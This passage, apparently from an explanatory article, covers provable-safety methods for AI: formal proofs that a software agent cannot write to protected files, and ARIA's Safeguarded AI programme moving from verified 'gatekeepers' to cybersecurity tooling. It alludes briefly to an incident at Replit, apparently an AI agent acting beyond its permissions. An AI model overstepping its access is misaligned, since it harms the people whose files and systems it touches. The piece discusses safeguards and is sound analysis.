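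The disagreement is narrower for software than for the world at large. The rules of a programming language are already mathematical, so a proof that an agent can't write to a protected file doesn't require a model of human behavior. Such a proof would have addressed part of what went wrong at Replit, though it would still depend on the hardware working and on people setting the permissions correctly.

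The British programme has moved towards such problems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, started Safeguarded AI in 2024. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". (This is a general idea, not the switching method of the same name.)

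Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The new plan aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) had explained that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in other fields.

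The programme was still funding projects in autumn 2026, with a 31 October deadline for the latest round of applications, and is due to end in late 2027. The two stated reasons for the change don't include world models proving impossible, so the new direction doesn't settle the dispute. Even success in cybersecurity would mostly test proofs about code and hardware, and would leave open whether anyone can write a world model that predicts how people respond to an agent's messages.
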